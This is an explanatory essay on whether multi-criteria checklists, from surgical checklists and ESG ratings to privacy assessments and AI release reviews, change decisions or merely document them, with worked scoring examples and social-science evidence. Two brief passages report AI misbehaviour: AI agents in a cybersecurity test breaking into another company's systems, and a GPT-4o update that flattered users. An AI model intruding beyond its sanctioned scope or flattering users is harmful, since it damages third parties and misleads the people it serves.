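# Do multi-criteria checklists change decisions, or only how decisions are documented?

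## What it means for a checklist to change a decision

A multi-criteria checklist is a fixed list of distinct considerations that someone must answer, check or score before making a decision. Surgical teams go through one before they operate, and fund managers, privacy officers and AI companies have their own versions. The term covers scorecards and written impact assessments as well as tick-box forms. Supporters expect these lists to improve decisions, while sceptics suspect that people decide as they would have anyway and then fill in the form. They often have different measurements in mind, so it helps to define some terms before looking at results.

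### Lists in four fields

The best-known surgical checklist, set out in a World Health Organization manual (WHO, 2008), adds three pauses to an operation: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse confirm aloud who the patient is, what they are about to do and where on the body. They also confirm that the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the past hour.

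Investors use ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance criteria. The rating firm MSCI (2020) scores a company on issues such as business ethics and tax transparency, takes a weighted average, adjusts it for the company's industry and converts the result into a rating from AAA to CCC. A fund might then refuse to buy anything below a certain rating.

Suppose a city wants to use cameras to read number plates and charge for parking. Before the project starts, officials write a privacy impact assessment (EU law calls its version a data protection impact assessment), in which they describe what data the cameras will collect, why the city needs it, what could go wrong for drivers and how to reduce those risks.

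An AI developer holds a release review to decide whether, when and with what safeguards to release a model. The review usually follows a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities or behaviours to required safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

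These lists work in different ways, and a reminder list works by guarding against forgetting. *Checklists*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, separates slips, which happen when attention lapses during a familiar task, from mistakes, which come from inexperience or poor training. Checklists are suited to preventing slips, which account for most errors in health care. This limits how far lessons from surgery apply to the other three fields, because a fund manager or an AI executive rarely forgets a criterion but finds it hard to decide how much weight to give it.

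A scored list is meant to settle that with numbers. The evaluator multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds up the results. In *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven (2000) argued that judging each criterion separately weakens the halo effect, where one admired feature influences the whole verdict. He also called this scoring method invalid. Choosing a scoring rule is a separate problem. A written assessment, like the one for the parking cameras, has no total, so the reader must weigh the criteria.

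Any of these formats can contain a blocking criterion, an item that stops the decision when failed, regardless of the other items. Its effect depends largely on who can waive it. Under WHO's manual, the checklist coordinator, often a nurse, is supposed to hold the team back until it has dealt with each step, but the team can go ahead without a pulse oximeter (the clip that measures blood oxygen) to save life or limb. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends for or against deployment, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation.

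Hospitals can also decide later to block the next step until a checklist is complete. Kocman, Stöckelová and colleagues (2019), in *Neither magic bullet nor a mere tool*, followed British hospitals that were introducing a one-page "boarding card" for emergency abdominal surgery. Without changing the items on the card, one hospital told its administrators not to book an operating theatre until clinicians had completed all of them.

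### From the form to the world

A study of a checklist may measure any of four things. Completion means someone filled in the form or ticked the box. Adherence means someone carried out the action the item names. Decision change means the choice differs from the one people would have made without the checklist. The outcome is what happens afterwards.

| Link | Antibiotics before surgery | Number-plate cameras |
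|---|---|---|
| Completion | The nurse ticks the box | An official fills in the section on how long to keep data |
| Adherence | The patient gets the drug within the hour before the cut | Officials really compare shorter periods |
| Decision change | The surgeon waits for the drug, and would otherwise have started | The city keeps plate numbers for a day, and would otherwise have kept them for a year |
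| Outcome | Fewer patients get infections | A later data theft exposes one day of journeys |

Completion is the easiest of the four for hospitals and regulators to count, and official standards often require only completion. For example, *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for English health care, calls for the WHO checklist to be "completed for each surgical procedure".

Completion can far exceed adherence. Box-ticking usually means completion without adherence or decision change. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen hospital and compared the video with the patients' electronic records. The nurses had ticked off 89% of the items on average, but the teams covered only 47% on the video. The teams skipped the final pause in nine operations, yet it was recorded as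 done in 93% of cases. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, and an anaesthetist may check a machine without announcing it. But silent checks cannot explain a recorded pause that never took place. Several hospital staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* also said that colleagues marked the review as complete when it was not.

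A blank form is also weak evidence that nobody did the work. At one of the hospitals that Kocman and colleagues studied, a research nurse looked for the boarding cards of 17 emergency operations and found seven filled in, five of them fully. The improvement team took this as a failure of care. But an anaesthetist at the same hospital recalled leaving the card until after surgery because the patient was close to death.

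Adherence is hard to measure when an item calls for judgement. One question on the card was whether staff had actively warmed the patient. For a patient with a temperature of 39 degrees the right answer is no, but that answer counts against the team in an audit. The clinicians wanted to reword the item so that staff would confirm they had *considered* the risk of cold. That is fairer to good doctors, but an auditor cannot check whether a doctor considered the risk in the way they can check whether the patient had a blanket. Privacy assessments and release reviews consist largely of items like the reworded one, where staff confirm that they considered something.

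Adherence to a checklist also doesn't show that it changed decisions. According to WHO's manual, many of the checklist's steps were already routine practice around the world, though teams rarely followed all of them. A surgeon who would always give the antibiotic anyway will adhere to that item every time without the checklist changing the decision.

A changed decision may also fail to change the outcome. An ESG score may lead a fund to sell a company's shares while the company's emissions stay the same. MSCI defines the risks behind its ratings as those that may bring the company financial losses or benefits, so a fund can use the rating as intended without aiming to reduce emissions. An outcome can also improve without any identifiable decision having changed. If nurses speak up sooner because everyone in the room has given their name, patients may do better even though the surgeon's plan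 was the same.

### Compared with what?

A checklist changes a decision when people choose something they would not have chosen without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because only one of the two choices ever happens. The change can be a delay, a smaller launch or an added safeguard, as well as a different yes-or-no answer.

Researchers often ask the people involved whether a procedure changed a decision. They have long done this for environmental impact assessment, the study of a building project's environmental effects before the authorities give consent. The Office for Environmental Protection's *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)* cites a 2016 study in which only 13% of respondents felt that the procedure had led to extensive changes in project planning. The Office, a British watchdog, finds it "less clear" how far the procedure leads to better environmental results than that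 it makes people think about them. The 13% is informative, but it relies on respondents' guesses about what would have been planned without the procedure. They may credit it with changes that engineers would have made anyway to save money, or forget how an early sketch looked before anyone worried about the assessment.

A checklist's effect is also hard to isolate when several events happen at once. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its most capable models, including one called Astra, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. AI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI paused part of its training for two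 weeks. It quite possibly would have done so without a framework, since a break-in at another firm is reason enough, and *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the pause to the incident. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after staff determined on August 7 that the model might be Critical. That narrower measure is easier to trace to the checklist, though worried engineers might have done the same without a written threshold.

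### One hundred projects

Approval figures can be badly misleading because they leave out changes made before submission. Suppose a board reviews 100 projects in a year, approves 97 and blocks 3, but the sponsors had redesigned 20 of the 97 before submitting them.

Perhaps the sponsors made those 20 changes to save money, and the 3 blocked projects had already lost their funding. Then the review changed nothing. Or perhaps the sponsors redesigned all 20 because they expected the board to turn down the original plans, and the 3 blocked projects would otherwise have gone ahead. Then the review changed 23 decisions. In general, if the review caused *k* of the redesigns and *j* of the blocked projects would otherwise have proceeded, the share of decisions changed is

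(*k* + *j*) / 100, with *k* anywhere from 0 to 20 and *j* from 0 to 3.

That makes 84 possible combinations, all with a 97% approval rate. An outsider who counts only refusals would estimate the effect at 3% or less, when the true effect could be nearly eight times as large. The 100 projects would also exclude any that sponsors dropped without submitting.

The anticipation problem is that people change their plans because they expect the review, so its main effect may come before it starts. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts on safeguards before any formal finding. By the time it decides whether to release the model, it will tend to say yes. Astra reached the public on September 3, 2026, as the first OpenAI model rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development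 and release to strengthen the safeguards, but a table of approvals and refusals would show only the approval.

People who run a useless review can always defend it by claiming that sponsors changed their projects earlier, out of sight, in anticipation of it. That claim needs its own evidence, such as dated drafts from before the sponsors knew about the review, or similar projects just below the size at which the review applies. Sponsors may also respond by rewriting only the application, or by splitting one large project into two small ones that escape review. A fair count therefore has to cover changes to the project itself before submission, changes during the review, and conditions attached to the approval.

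A high refusal rate is also unreliable evidence that a checklist changes decisions. A board that blocks 30 projects in 100 may just be receiving rough drafts from sponsors who can easily resubmit.

### What records are worth on their own

A checklist may be worth keeping for the records it produces, even if the sceptics are right that it has never changed a decision.

The most obvious reason is accountability. OpenAI commits in its framework to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. If a release goes wrong, people can find out who knew of the danger and who overruled whom. In court, an assessment dated before the harm is evidence of what an organisation knew at the time, which may help either the organisation or the person suing it, depending on how careful the organisation was.

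Organisations can also learn from records. Under WHO's manual, coordinators should leave the box unticked when a team skips the oximeter in an emergency. A hospital that follows this rule can later identify those operations and check how the patients fared. Kocman and colleagues met a consultant who planned to have medical students count the ticks and plot them against deaths. If the ticks were as unreliable as those in Copenhagen, the plot would mislead by making a guess look precise. A record is useful only if it is accurate and somebody wants it. Few clinicians consulted the boarding card for patient information, because other forms already held most of the same details.

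### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial assigns the checklist at random, so the groups with and without it start out alike, apart from chance differences. Comparing them can show how the checklist affected decisions across a group, but not whether it changed any single decision. These trials usually test the checklist together with other changes. The trial behind the boarding card, for example, brought in 96 hospitals in stages, and its organisers also trained local leaders in persuasion and in reading data.

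In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a new law or a size limit, forces some organisations to use the checklist but not similar ones. The more alike the two groups are, the more reliable the result. Organisations that prepare early can distort it, because they have already changed by the day the law takes effect.

An observational study measures what people do without controlling who uses the checklist. It can measure completion and adherence very well, as the Copenhagen videos did, but it provides weaker evidence about causes. *Surgical safety checklist*, from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in WHO's pilot study. A before-and-after comparison like this cannot by itself separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those hospitals.

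A case report follows one decision closely. If the documents are good enough to rule out other causes, it can show that a checklist changed a decision at least once, and how. It cannot show how often this happens. Organisations also choose which cases to publish. The accounts of Astra's delay, for example, come from OpenAI.

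## Turning several criteria into one verdict

After a team scores a project on several criteria, it must still decide whether to go ahead. It can weigh the scores by feel or apply a rule that turns them into a single verdict. There are several reasonable rules, and they often give different verdicts on the same scores.

Suppose an AI developer has two versions of a model and wants to release one. Testers score each version from 0 to 10 on safeguards against misuse, honesty and usefulness, in that order. Version A scores (9, 3, 9) and version B scores (7, 7, 6). A is harder to misuse and more useful, but much less honest.

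### Four rules

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are a version's scores, and the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1, the total is

*S* = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂ + *w*₃ × *x*₃

With equal weights, A wins by 7.0 to 6.67. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which make honesty count most, B wins by 6.8 to 6.0. Weighted sums are compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The trade-off is the same at every score level. Under the second set of weights, a point of honesty is worth two and a half points of usefulness, whether honesty goes from 2 to 3 or from 9 to 10. A weighted sum therefore can't represent the view that fixing a model that constantly misleads users is urgent, but perfecting a fairly honest one matters little.

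The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

*G* = ∛(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃)

With the geometric mean, A gets 6.24 and B gets 6.65, so B wins without any extra weight on honesty. Low scores drag the result down, and a zero on any criterion makes it zero. Trade-offs are still possible, but the exchange rate depends on the current scores. Starting from A, the developer could give up 2.25 points of usefulness for one more point of honesty and get the same result, because 3 × 9 = 4 × 6.75. Using the geometric mean makes sense only if a score of zero really means none of the quality. If the testers had used a scale from 10 to 20, A would have (19, 13, 19), B would have (17, 17, 16), and A would win. Shifting the scale this way doesn't change which option wins under a weighted sum.

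A floor is the simplest kind of blocking criterion. With a minimum *t* for each criterion, a version passes only if

*x*₁ ≥ *t*₁, *x*₂ ≥ *t*₂ and *x*₃ ≥ *t*₃

With every floor at 5, A fails on honesty and B passes. A version that scores 4.9 on honesty fails however useful it is, while a 10 is treated the same as a 5, so a small testing error near the floor can change the verdict. With every floor at 7, both versions would fail. Being able to reject every version is an advantage over rules that only rank, because a ranking always puts some version first, even when none is fit for release. But if several versions pass, the developer needs another rule to choose among them.

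Under lexical ordering, the developer compares versions on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. A wins if safeguards come first, and B wins if honesty does. This method relies on an extreme assumption about trade-offs, which the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that under trumping, any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. With safeguards first, a useless and thoroughly dishonest version scoring (7.1, 0, 0) would beat B. People who say that safety comes first probably mean that a version must meet a minimum standard of safety.

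| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.0 | 6.67 | A |
| Weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | B |
| Geometric mean | 6.24 | 6.65 | B |
| Floor of 5 on each criterion | Fails on honesty | Passes | B |
| Lexical, safeguards first | 9 | 7 | A |
| Lexical, honesty first | 3 | 7 | B |

### How a hopeless option can change the winner

Raw measurements rarely share a scale. Testers might measure safeguards as the percentage of attacks blocked and usefulness as minutes saved. One way to make them comparable is to give the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best option 1, with the rest in proportion:

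(score − worst) / (best − worst)

With only A and B on the list, A gets (1, 0, 1) and B gets (0, 1, 0), so A wins by 2 to 1. We then add version C, which nobody would release, and which scores 0 on safeguards, 3 on honesty and 0 on usefulness. C's zeros widen the range on safeguards from 2 points to 9, and on usefulness from 3 points to 9. B now gets 7/9 for safeguards, 1 for honesty and 6/9 for usefulness, a total of 2.44. A still has 2, so B wins, although neither version has changed.

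This is called rank reversal, and it happens because dividing by the range sets the weights. Before C was added, a raw point of honesty counted for half as much as a raw point of safeguards (1/4 against 1/2). Afterwards it counted for more than twice as much (1/4 against 1/9), although nobody had decided that honesty had become more important. A manager who wanted B could make B win by adding C to the shortlist. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 10, prevents this because other entries can't move them.

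### Criteria as voters

Elections have a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates with the Borda count. Three voters rank four candidates, and a candidate earns four points for each first place, three for each second, and so on. Candidate B beats candidate A by 11 to 10. Then one voter, who already preferred A to B, moves B from second place to last. A now wins by 10 to 9, though no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

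The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Put criteria in place of voters, so that each criterion ranks the options from best to worst. Arrow's conditions for a rule that combines those rankings then become:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
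- If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The order of any two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Counting how many criteria each version wins, for example, can produce a cycle. A beats B on two of the three criteria. Another version, D, scores (10, 5, 5). B beats D on honesty and usefulness, and D beats A on safeguards and honesty. If the reviewers compare two of these versions and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins.

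Scored checklists can avoid this problem because Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and a score of 3 for honesty gives more information than "A comes last on honesty". If a 7 for honesty means the same as a 7 for safeguards, an equally weighted sum meets all five conditions, adapted to scores. Even verbal grades such as "good" and "poor" are enough if they mean the same across criteria, because reviewers can then rank each option by its middle grade. But meeting Arrow's conditions doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict. A beats B by 9 to 7 on middle score, and would still do so if A's honesty score fell to zero.

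It is also less obvious that all five conditions are desirable for criteria. The non-dictatorship condition prevents one voter from always deciding an election, but a developer may want one criterion to always take priority. Lexical ordering allows this and gives up only the non-dictatorship condition.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection, about moral values. A moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank the same options only one way, so a rule for combining criteria needn't handle every possible set of rankings. Her objection is weaker for a checklist, because the developer should write the rule before seeing the test results, when almost any pattern of scores could turn up. Arrow made the same argument for requiring a rule to handle every set of rankings, which was that nobody knows the rankings when they choose the rule.

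Precise scores don't help unless they are comparable across criteria. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each voter's preferences have exact strengths, if those strengths can't be compared between voters. In a release review, the criteria take the place of voters, so precise scores help only if a 7 for honesty can be compared with a 7 for safeguards.

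### Criteria with no common unit

Many philosophers doubt that such different criteria share a scale. Criteria are incommensurable when they have no common unit for trading one against another. Philosophers also apply the word to whole options, and Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes its meanings as "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

Under Joseph Raz's strict definition from 1986, two options are incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value" (quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*). Raz's example is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it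 doesn't seem to be.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets this out as the small-improvement argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since anything better than A would then be better than B too.

Chang imagines a university committee comparing two philosophers for a post. The committee reads everything both have written, argues about it at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Sceptics reply that one must be better and the committee just can't tell which. Chang answers that the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and that in some cases people could hardly fail to know if one option were better. For example, someone who tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to them is unlikely to be wrong.

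Suppose A+ scores (9, 3, 9.1), a tenth of a point more than A on usefulness. Reviewers who couldn't choose between A and B would probably not say that this makes A+ better than B. But one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. So if Chang is right, totals of 7.0 for A and 6.67 for B rank A as better even though it is neither better than B, worse than B nor equal to it.

Chang thinks options like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. They are then still comparable, so her view stops short of making total scores meaningless. To argue for this, she compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. One small step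 shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap: if removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable" is a vague word, the small steps prove nothing. Chang recognises this danger but denies that the word is vague, while conceding that one of the arguments for this may not be decisive. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better than" is vague, so there may be no fact about which of two careers is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

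Reviewers can use a checklist before this dispute is settled, because everyone in it can agree that Talentlessi is worse than Mozart. Similarly, B beats C on every criterion, so it has the higher total under any weights. Totals are least reliable for close calls between very different options, but reviewers can still use them there if they allow more than one set of weights. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and the two are on a par if either preference is rationally permitted. Reviewers could apply this by agreeing on a range of acceptable weights, say 20% to 50% for honesty, and calling A better than B only if it wins across the whole range. Weighted sums alone then produce the same pattern as Chang's argument: A and B are undecided, A+ beats A whenever usefulness has any weight, and A+ and B are still undecided.

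A fixed total also prevents a series of swaps from leaving the developer with a worse version than it started with. Suppose the developer replaces A with a version scoring (7, 7, 5), and later replaces that with one scoring (8, 3, 8). Reviewers might accept each swap because neither option seemed better than the other. But the final version is worse than A on safeguards and usefulness and no more honest. A developer that refused any swap that lowered a fixed total could not end up with this version. Philosophers raise the same problem about people who keep switching careers.

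Some criteria should probably stay out of the sum. Raz describes someone who is offered money to leave their spouse for a month and is indignant at the offer. He attributes the indignation to the fact that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of having that kind of relationship, not to companionship being worth more than the money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Still, a reviewer could reasonably feel the same about trading deaths off against points for usefulness, and a floor lets them refuse to do so.

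Chang's argument for parity also excludes cases where gains on one criterion can't be balanced against losses on another. The example is an old view among economists that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's. On that view, a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Some model releases may be such cases, since the victims of misuse are often not the people who find the model useful.

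### Crude weights against expert judgement

The best defence of totals comes from psychological research on their accuracy. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' overall judgements with formulas that added up the same information. The weights in a "proper" formula are fitted to past outcomes, while those in an "improper" one come from elsewhere, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. Dawes built on a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, which had reviewed evidence that proper formulas predict better than clinicians do, and added that improper formulas usually do too.

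The table gives correlations between predictions and what happened, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

| What they predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
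| Later staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The 0.19 in the last row is uncertain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students. But a few bad judges don't explain the pattern. In the study of psychiatric patients, only 5 of 29 clinicians beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than formulas modelled on their own judgements. Another researcher reanalysed the data after correcting for skewed figures and got the opposite result.

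Dawes's explanation is that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict survival. This is good evidence for having experts score items separately, as Scriven also recommended.

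Even a two-item formula can help predict whether a couple is happy. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of subtracting how often couples argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a later study, one woman counted both and decided to get a divorce, so the scorecard seems to have changed a decision in her case. Counting may also have distorted the couples' ratings of their own happiness. The score's correlation with happiness was 0.81 in that study, where couples rated their happiness after counting, compared with 0.40 in an earlier study. A developer would face the same problem if staff who knew a model's score later judged how well its release had gone.

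Why do the exact weights matter so little? If *X* and *Y* are two standardised, uncorrelated scores, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. More generally, if the correlation between *X* and *Y* is *r*, the correlation between the two totals is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

At *r* = 0.5, the correlation between the two totals is 0.93. It falls to 0.5 at *r* = −0.5 and to zero at *r* = −0.8. Dawes notes that the robustness seems to hold as long as the criteria aren't negatively correlated. Release reviews may often fail to meet that condition, because developers drop versions that are worse on everything, and the remaining ones tend to be good at different things, as A and B are.

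Dawes also warns that adding scores in different units is nonsensical unless the evaluator standardises them first. One odd applicant among hundreds of students barely affects the standardised scores, but one odd entry in a shortlist of two or three models can reverse the result, as C did.

### Which release criteria have an outcome?

Every comparison in the table needed an outcome, such as a grade or a diagnosis, to show which method predicted better. A release review has outcomes for some of its criteria. Usefulness is the easiest to measure, since a developer can soon see whether people keep using a model and whether it finishes their tasks. Some honesty failures are also noticed quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. Others may never be noticed, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. For ordinary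 misuse, such as fraud, developers can count the cases they catch.

Scores are hardest to check for the severe harms in OpenAI's framework, such as mass deaths, because no developer has a long record of releases that includes catastrophes. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per criterion before they reliably beat equal ones. For three criteria that means 45 to 60 releases, and the early ones might be poor guides to much more capable models. The data would also leave out blocked models, just as studies of student selection can't follow rejected applicants. A developer could instead check the scores against more immediate outcomes, such as whether outside testers later get past the safeguards, but would then have to assume that these outcomes predict severe harms.

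Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, and gave the example of a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet with the highest score was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police chief had recommended, and the city council adopted it.

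That looks like a real change in the decision, since the city adopted a different bullet from the one the chief had asked for. The list of criteria probably contributed more to the change than the weights did. The chosen bullet beat the old one on both counts, so any weights would have ranked it higher. All but eight bullets were inferior overall to some other bullet, and Dawes points out that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Nobody checked the choice against later shootings.

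A deeper difference is that in student selection, test scores and school grades are both signs of one thing, success at university, so data can settle the right weights. In release decisions, honesty and usefulness each matter in themselves, so even perfect knowledge of what A and B would do after release wouldn't reveal how much usefulness a point of honesty is worth. Dawes's evidence therefore strongly supports using a formula within a criterion, for instance to combine twenty test results into one estimate of misuse risk, but it gives much less support to a formula that adds that estimate to a usefulness score.

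Dawes also defended correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the best from a group. But release reviewers often have only one model to assess and must decide whether it is safe enough. A formula that ranks models very well could still lead reviewers to approve too many.

None of this shows that executives weighing the scores by feel would do better. Dawes complained that critics always assumed a better judge existed but never produced one. Those who defend unaided judgement in release reviews also lack data on outcomes, so they have no more evidence for their view.

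### Weights chosen to fit the decision

If no outcome can show that a set of weights is wrong, people can choose the weights to suit themselves. ESG raters, who each choose their own criteria and weights, often disagree about the same company. Within an organisation, the danger is that someone picks the weights after deciding what to do.

With A and B this is easy. A's total minus B's is

2*w*₁ − 4*w*₂ + 3*w*₃

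Because the weights add up to 1, A wins whenever honesty's weight is below a third, and B wins whenever it is above three-sevenths, or about 43%. In between, the result depends on how the other two criteria share the rest. A manager who has already promised A to customers can give honesty 30%, and one who prefers B can give it 45%, without either number looking strange on a form. The file will then contain a careful calculation that leads to the decision, though the decision came first. A reader can't tell from the finished form alone whether the calculation settled the matter.

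Changing the weights can justify only some decisions. No set of weights puts C ahead of A, which is at least as good on every criterion. Some reasonable compromises can't win either. Suppose version E scores (8, 4, 7). It beats A on honesty and B on both safeguards and usefulness, yet no weights make it the winner, because the average of A and B is (8, 5, 7.5), which is as good as E or better on every criterion. A manager who wants E can instead change the rule to require at least 4 for honesty, then pick the version with the strongest safeguards among those that pass. E wins under that rule. A manager who can choose the rule as well as the weights can therefore justify more decisions than one who can choose only the weights.

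Setting the rule and the weights before testing removes most of this freedom, and a dated record of them is much better evidence than a total. But scoring still requires judgement. Under the weights that favoured B, raising A's honesty score from 3 to 5 increases its total from 6.0 to 7.0, above B's 6.8, and also lets A meet a floor of 5. Fixing the weights in advance won't stop people who want to release A from raising its total this way if they also score its honesty.

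## Why forms get completed without changing anything

A manager who adjusts a score to suit a decision at least has to think about the form. Staff can also fill in a checklist with hardly any thought, and an organisation may keep using such a checklist for years. Filling it in takes time, so presumably somebody benefits from it.

### What an organisation gains from an unused form

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the procedures help with the work. A hospital with a safety checklist looks responsible to patients, regulators and insurers. But a procedure designed for outsiders often gets in the way of daily work, so managers let staff carry on as before and avoid checking closely. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for this lasting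 gap between formal procedures and what people do. If Meyer and Rowan are right, hospitals are likely to adopt checklists when outsiders start to expect them, rather than in response to the problems that checklists address. Managers are also likely to count completed forms but seldom watch operations.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added the courts to this account. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do, so many of them set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Such measures are symbolic compliance when they display a commitment to the law without changing how the employer treats people. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the existence of these structures as a sign of fair treatment, without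 asking whether they worked. If she is right, completion of a checklist should rise sharply once courts or regulators accept the form as proof, while adherence barely changes.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that an organisation can follow its own procedures and still achieve nothing. They described two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, staff don't do what the policy requires. In a gap between means and ends, they do it, but it has little to do with the goal. Suppose a surgical team reads out every item on its checklist before every operation, but most of the deaths at its hospital come from infections that patients catch on the ward. The hospital has a means–ends gap, and a video of the operating room would show nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell expected closer monitoring to make this kind of gap more common,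 because organisations under scrutiny start to follow their policies.

### When the ticks become a target

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubted that inspection would cure box-ticking. He argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, which largely means its records. Organisations respond by improving their records, so an audit should improve paperwork more than it improves the work.

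Two older ideas raise a similar worry. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. Careful hospital teams may well tick more boxes than careless ones, so ticks can indicate good care until the hospital starts counting them and careless teams tick the boxes too. Goodhart's law predicts that completion will rise while its connection with good care weakens. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that using a number to make decisions also corrupts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's law predicts that care itself may get worse, for example because a nurse turns to the screen to finish the form while the rest of the team is talking.

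A little arithmetic shows why honest staff might tick a box falsely. Suppose a nurse knows that the team skipped a check. Leaving the box blank brings a certain reprimand, with cost *b*. Ticking it risks a larger penalty *f*, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *p*. If these costs were all that mattered, the nurse would tick the box whenever

*p* × *f* < *b*

An audit that looks only for blanks raises *b* and leaves *p* close to zero.

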